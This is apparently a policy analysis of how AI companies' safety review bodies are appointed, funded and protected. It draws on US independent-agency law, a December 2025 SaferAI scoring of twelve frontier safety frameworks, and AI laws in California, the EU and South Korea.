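Staggered terms delay a change of majority less than they seem to. Suppose a company appoints the members of a nine-seat body, three seats come up each year, and seven members would block a release. Replacing three of those seven would leave the blockers in the minority. The company could do that in one year if all three departing members were blockers, and in two years at most. Staggering therefore protects a decision due next month much better than the body's direction over several years.

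The term sheet sets fixed three-year terms but doesn't stagger them. If all the members start together, all their seats come up together.

Longer terms give more protection but make it slower to bring in missing expertise. A body chosen for its knowledge of biological weapons might need a specialist in AI agents long before a seat became free. It could hire an adviser in the meantime. Schuett and colleagues mention that a board could give outside experts a vote on a single issue, but if the company chose the experts, it would in effect be expanding the board temporarily.

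### Pay and the charter

Under the term sheet, AI laboratories and large investors would contribute to a pool that pays members. No contributor could provide more than 20% of the money, and two years of funding would have to be in place before the body published its first judgment. The cap requires at least five contributors. If there were exactly five and one left, at least one of the others would have to exceed the limit to maintain the budget.

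An independent pool doesn't stop members from wanting to keep a well-paid seat. Schuett and colleagues cite a report that members of Meta's Oversight Board receive six-figure salaries, while Axon paid its advisers $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting attended. Meta's members have more to lose if their terms aren't renewed, but a company could hardly expect serious part-time work at Axon's rates.

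All these rules depend on who can change the charter. Schuett and colleagues point out that senior managers or directors can disband an internal body whenever they like. An outside body can have a contract with the company, but Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that the contract is least binding when it is most needed, because a laboratory that would waste years of work by stopping could withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the contract to set out what happens in each case, and want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make supervision a condition of doing business.

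A charter that is hard to amend also makes mistakes hard to correct, and Meta's charter has kept its Oversight Board from expanding into work for AI companies. A fixed review date would let the company and the review body correct errors, but the company could then refuse to renew the charter unless the body was made weaker.

### Published votes and notice to a regulator

Publishing votes would let outsiders compare a body's decisions before and after its members change, which AI companies' secrecy now makes almost impossible. It would not protect any member's seat. In Sweden, senior judges on the Council on Legislation publish their opinion of a proposed law before parliament votes. They cannot stop the law, but a government that ignores their opinion has to do so openly. Rosenbacke and colleagues model their proposed body on the council.

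Publishing each member's vote also lets the company identify whom to replace. Chinese listed companies must disclose how independent directors vote, and dissenters were less likely to get another term. A body could publish its reasons and the vote count without names, though if the body is small, managers might still guess who objected. For decisions inside a laboratory, Rosenbacke and colleagues would let only an independent supervisor see objectors' names, so that junior staff could object safely.

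Notifying a regulator of membership changes would be most useful with a waiting period, during which the old members kept their seats and the new ones could not vote. Without a waiting period, the regulator may learn of a change just before the decision it affects. Waiting is impractical when a member resigns suddenly or has a conflict of interest. If the regulator can object to appointments, a government could use that power to get reviewers who share its politics.

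### The comparison with US independent agencies

Some of these safeguards have long existed in US independent agencies, whose leaders are partly independent of the president. Caputo (2024) proposed in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that AI companies copy them. One model was the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms and can be removed only for cause. It funds itself from interest on government securities.

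The main example of a group needing such protection was OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The chief executive controlled its membership, yet the board relied on it for the information needed to check the chief executive. Yearly changes of membership also left little time for members to build up experience. Caputo recommended three changes:

- Members should have protection from removal.
- The board should ratify appointments, where before leadership only had to consult it.
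- The group's money should come from a fund that does not depend on the company's growth.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework includes neither protection from removal nor ratification by the board. Ratification might not have changed much, since boards and shareholders often approve whoever the chief executive puts forward. Caputo acknowledges that protected safety staff could slow decisions, and that money spent on them can't be used to develop useful products.

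The law on agencies has since changed. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says that after the U.S. Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, the president can probably also remove members of dozens of similar agencies at will. On the same day, the court voted five to four to uphold Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority relied on the history of the first national banks, which had a similar independence. Of the two agencies Caputo named as examples, only the Federal Reserve still has this protection.

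Neither ruling stops companies from protecting their reviewers. The court's main argument in *Slaughter* was that officials should answer to the president because the president answers to the people. That argument applies poorly to AI companies, because the public doesn't elect their chief executives.

Other parts of the court's reasoning also apply to companies. The court quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that shared executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". A chief executive could similarly blame a protected safety group for a bad decision. The court added that officials who are independent of the president often become more subservient to Congress. A safety group might likewise come to depend on the directors who renew its members' terms.

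In *Cook*, the president had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over allegations of mortgage fraud. The court held that she was entitled to notice and a chance to answer the charges first, perhaps only in writing, and that judges could keep her in office during her lawsuit. In Slaughter's case, the court had blocked an order that would have kept her in office during the litigation. A safety reviewer who wins a case a year after a release can no longer vote on that release, so a charter should let members keep their seats until someone independent has settled any dispute over their removal.

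The charter should also define "cause". In *Cook*, the government argued that the word covered any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, while Cook argued for a short list of serious failings. The court found the government's reading too lenient and Cook's too strict, but did not settle the exact meaning. A company that wrote only "for cause" in its charter would risk the same dispute.

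The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority for agencies' decisions. Where the president's party holds only a bare majority of seats, a supermajority rule would require at least one vote from outside the party. Such rules don't restrict removals, but they can slow an agency or prevent it from acting. In an AI company, a stalled review body would delay a release only if the release needed its approval.

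### What twelve companies have promised

Companies' published safety frameworks, which explain how they manage severe risks, show how much of this they have publicly promised. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, scored twelve of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention a practice, and 100% means its commitment is exemplary. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

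Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The table gives the scores for governance as a whole and for three of its parts: board oversight (a board committee responsible for risk), challenge (people who can push back against management's decisions), and internal audit (an independent team inside the company that checks how it manages risk).

| Company | Governance overall | Board oversight | Challenge | Internal audit |
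|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| G42 | 38% | 10% or less | 50% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 10% or less | 50% | 0% |
| Amazon | 21% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 0% |
| Naver | 18% | 90% | 10% or less | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | 25% | 0% |
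| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% |
| Magic | 10% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 0% |
| Cohere | 7% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 0% |

OpenAI scored 90% for board oversight because its Safety and Security Committee can demand information and the board can reverse management's decisions. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. Anthropic scored 75% on a separate criterion for oversight from outside the board because of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Ten of the other companies scored zero on that criterion.

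It is hard to tell from a high score who controls a body's membership. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group scored 90% as an advisory committee, although management controls its membership and can bypass it. The researchers checked whether a framework contains a commitment, and they acknowledge that they could not judge how well the commitment works or whether the company keeps it. Scoring also involved judgement, and SaferAI had helped G42, which came second on governance, write its framework.

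A company that matched the best existing commitment on every governance criterion would score 75%, while the median score was 20%, the widest gap of the four areas studied. Banks and other industries have long used board risk committees and internal audit, so the researchers suggest that AI companies may have failed to adopt known methods, whereas some other parts of AI risk management still need new ones.

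Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest because its framework falls under the company's independent internal audit, but it is unclear whether the auditors examine AI risks or only check that staff followed procedures. Checking procedures could still reveal whether a company had broken its own rules on appointing and removing members. Schuett and colleagues consider internal auditors and outside assurance providers the most objective sources of information for an ethics board. Internal auditors need protection too, because a chief executive who can dismiss the head of audit can put pressure on the whole team.

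### Changes to the frameworks

Two companies revised their frameworks while the researchers were studying them. Google DeepMind's earlier version named three councils that could review its decisions. The new one refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so a reader can't tell which body reviews a model or whether its membership has changed. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" in several places. Neither company clearly explained the changes, and either might have kept stronger practices internally.

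Anthropic changed its framework in February 2026, after the scoring, and removed its promise to pause on its own if necessary, but it published its reasons at length. The researchers had marked Anthropic down for having no board committee dedicated to risk, and by October it had one, with two members. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August, and its safety committee gained a fifth member in September.

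Under the White House accord, companies promised to create internal teams and board committees, which could raise their scores for internal audit and board oversight. Five of the six signatories are among the twelve companies or own one of them, and the sixth, SpaceX, owns xAI. None scored above 25% for internal audit. But the accord doesn't name an outside body to appoint members, so each company will presumably choose them itself.

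### What AI laws require

No AI law in force by December 2026 appears to protect members of a company's review body from removal or to take away the company's power to appoint them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. The company writes the framework, so it decides whether to include rules on membership. The risk of a fine would make such rules more credible, but it also gives the company a reason to leave them out.

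The European Union's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, sets criteria for safety frameworks but lets companies choose their own evaluators.

South Korea's AI law, in force since 22 January 2026, deals with review bodies more directly. It encourages the creation of AI ethics committees, according to the introduction to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* explains that AI businesses may set up these committees to help them follow national ethics principles. Korean law doesn't generally require a company to have a dedicated AI committee, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026). Any conditions on the membership of an ethics committee therefore affect only companies that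 choose to create one.

The legal limits on OpenAI's safety committee are stricter, but California and Delaware obtained them through their supervision of charities. The two states would not have the same leverage over a developer that had always been an ordinary company.
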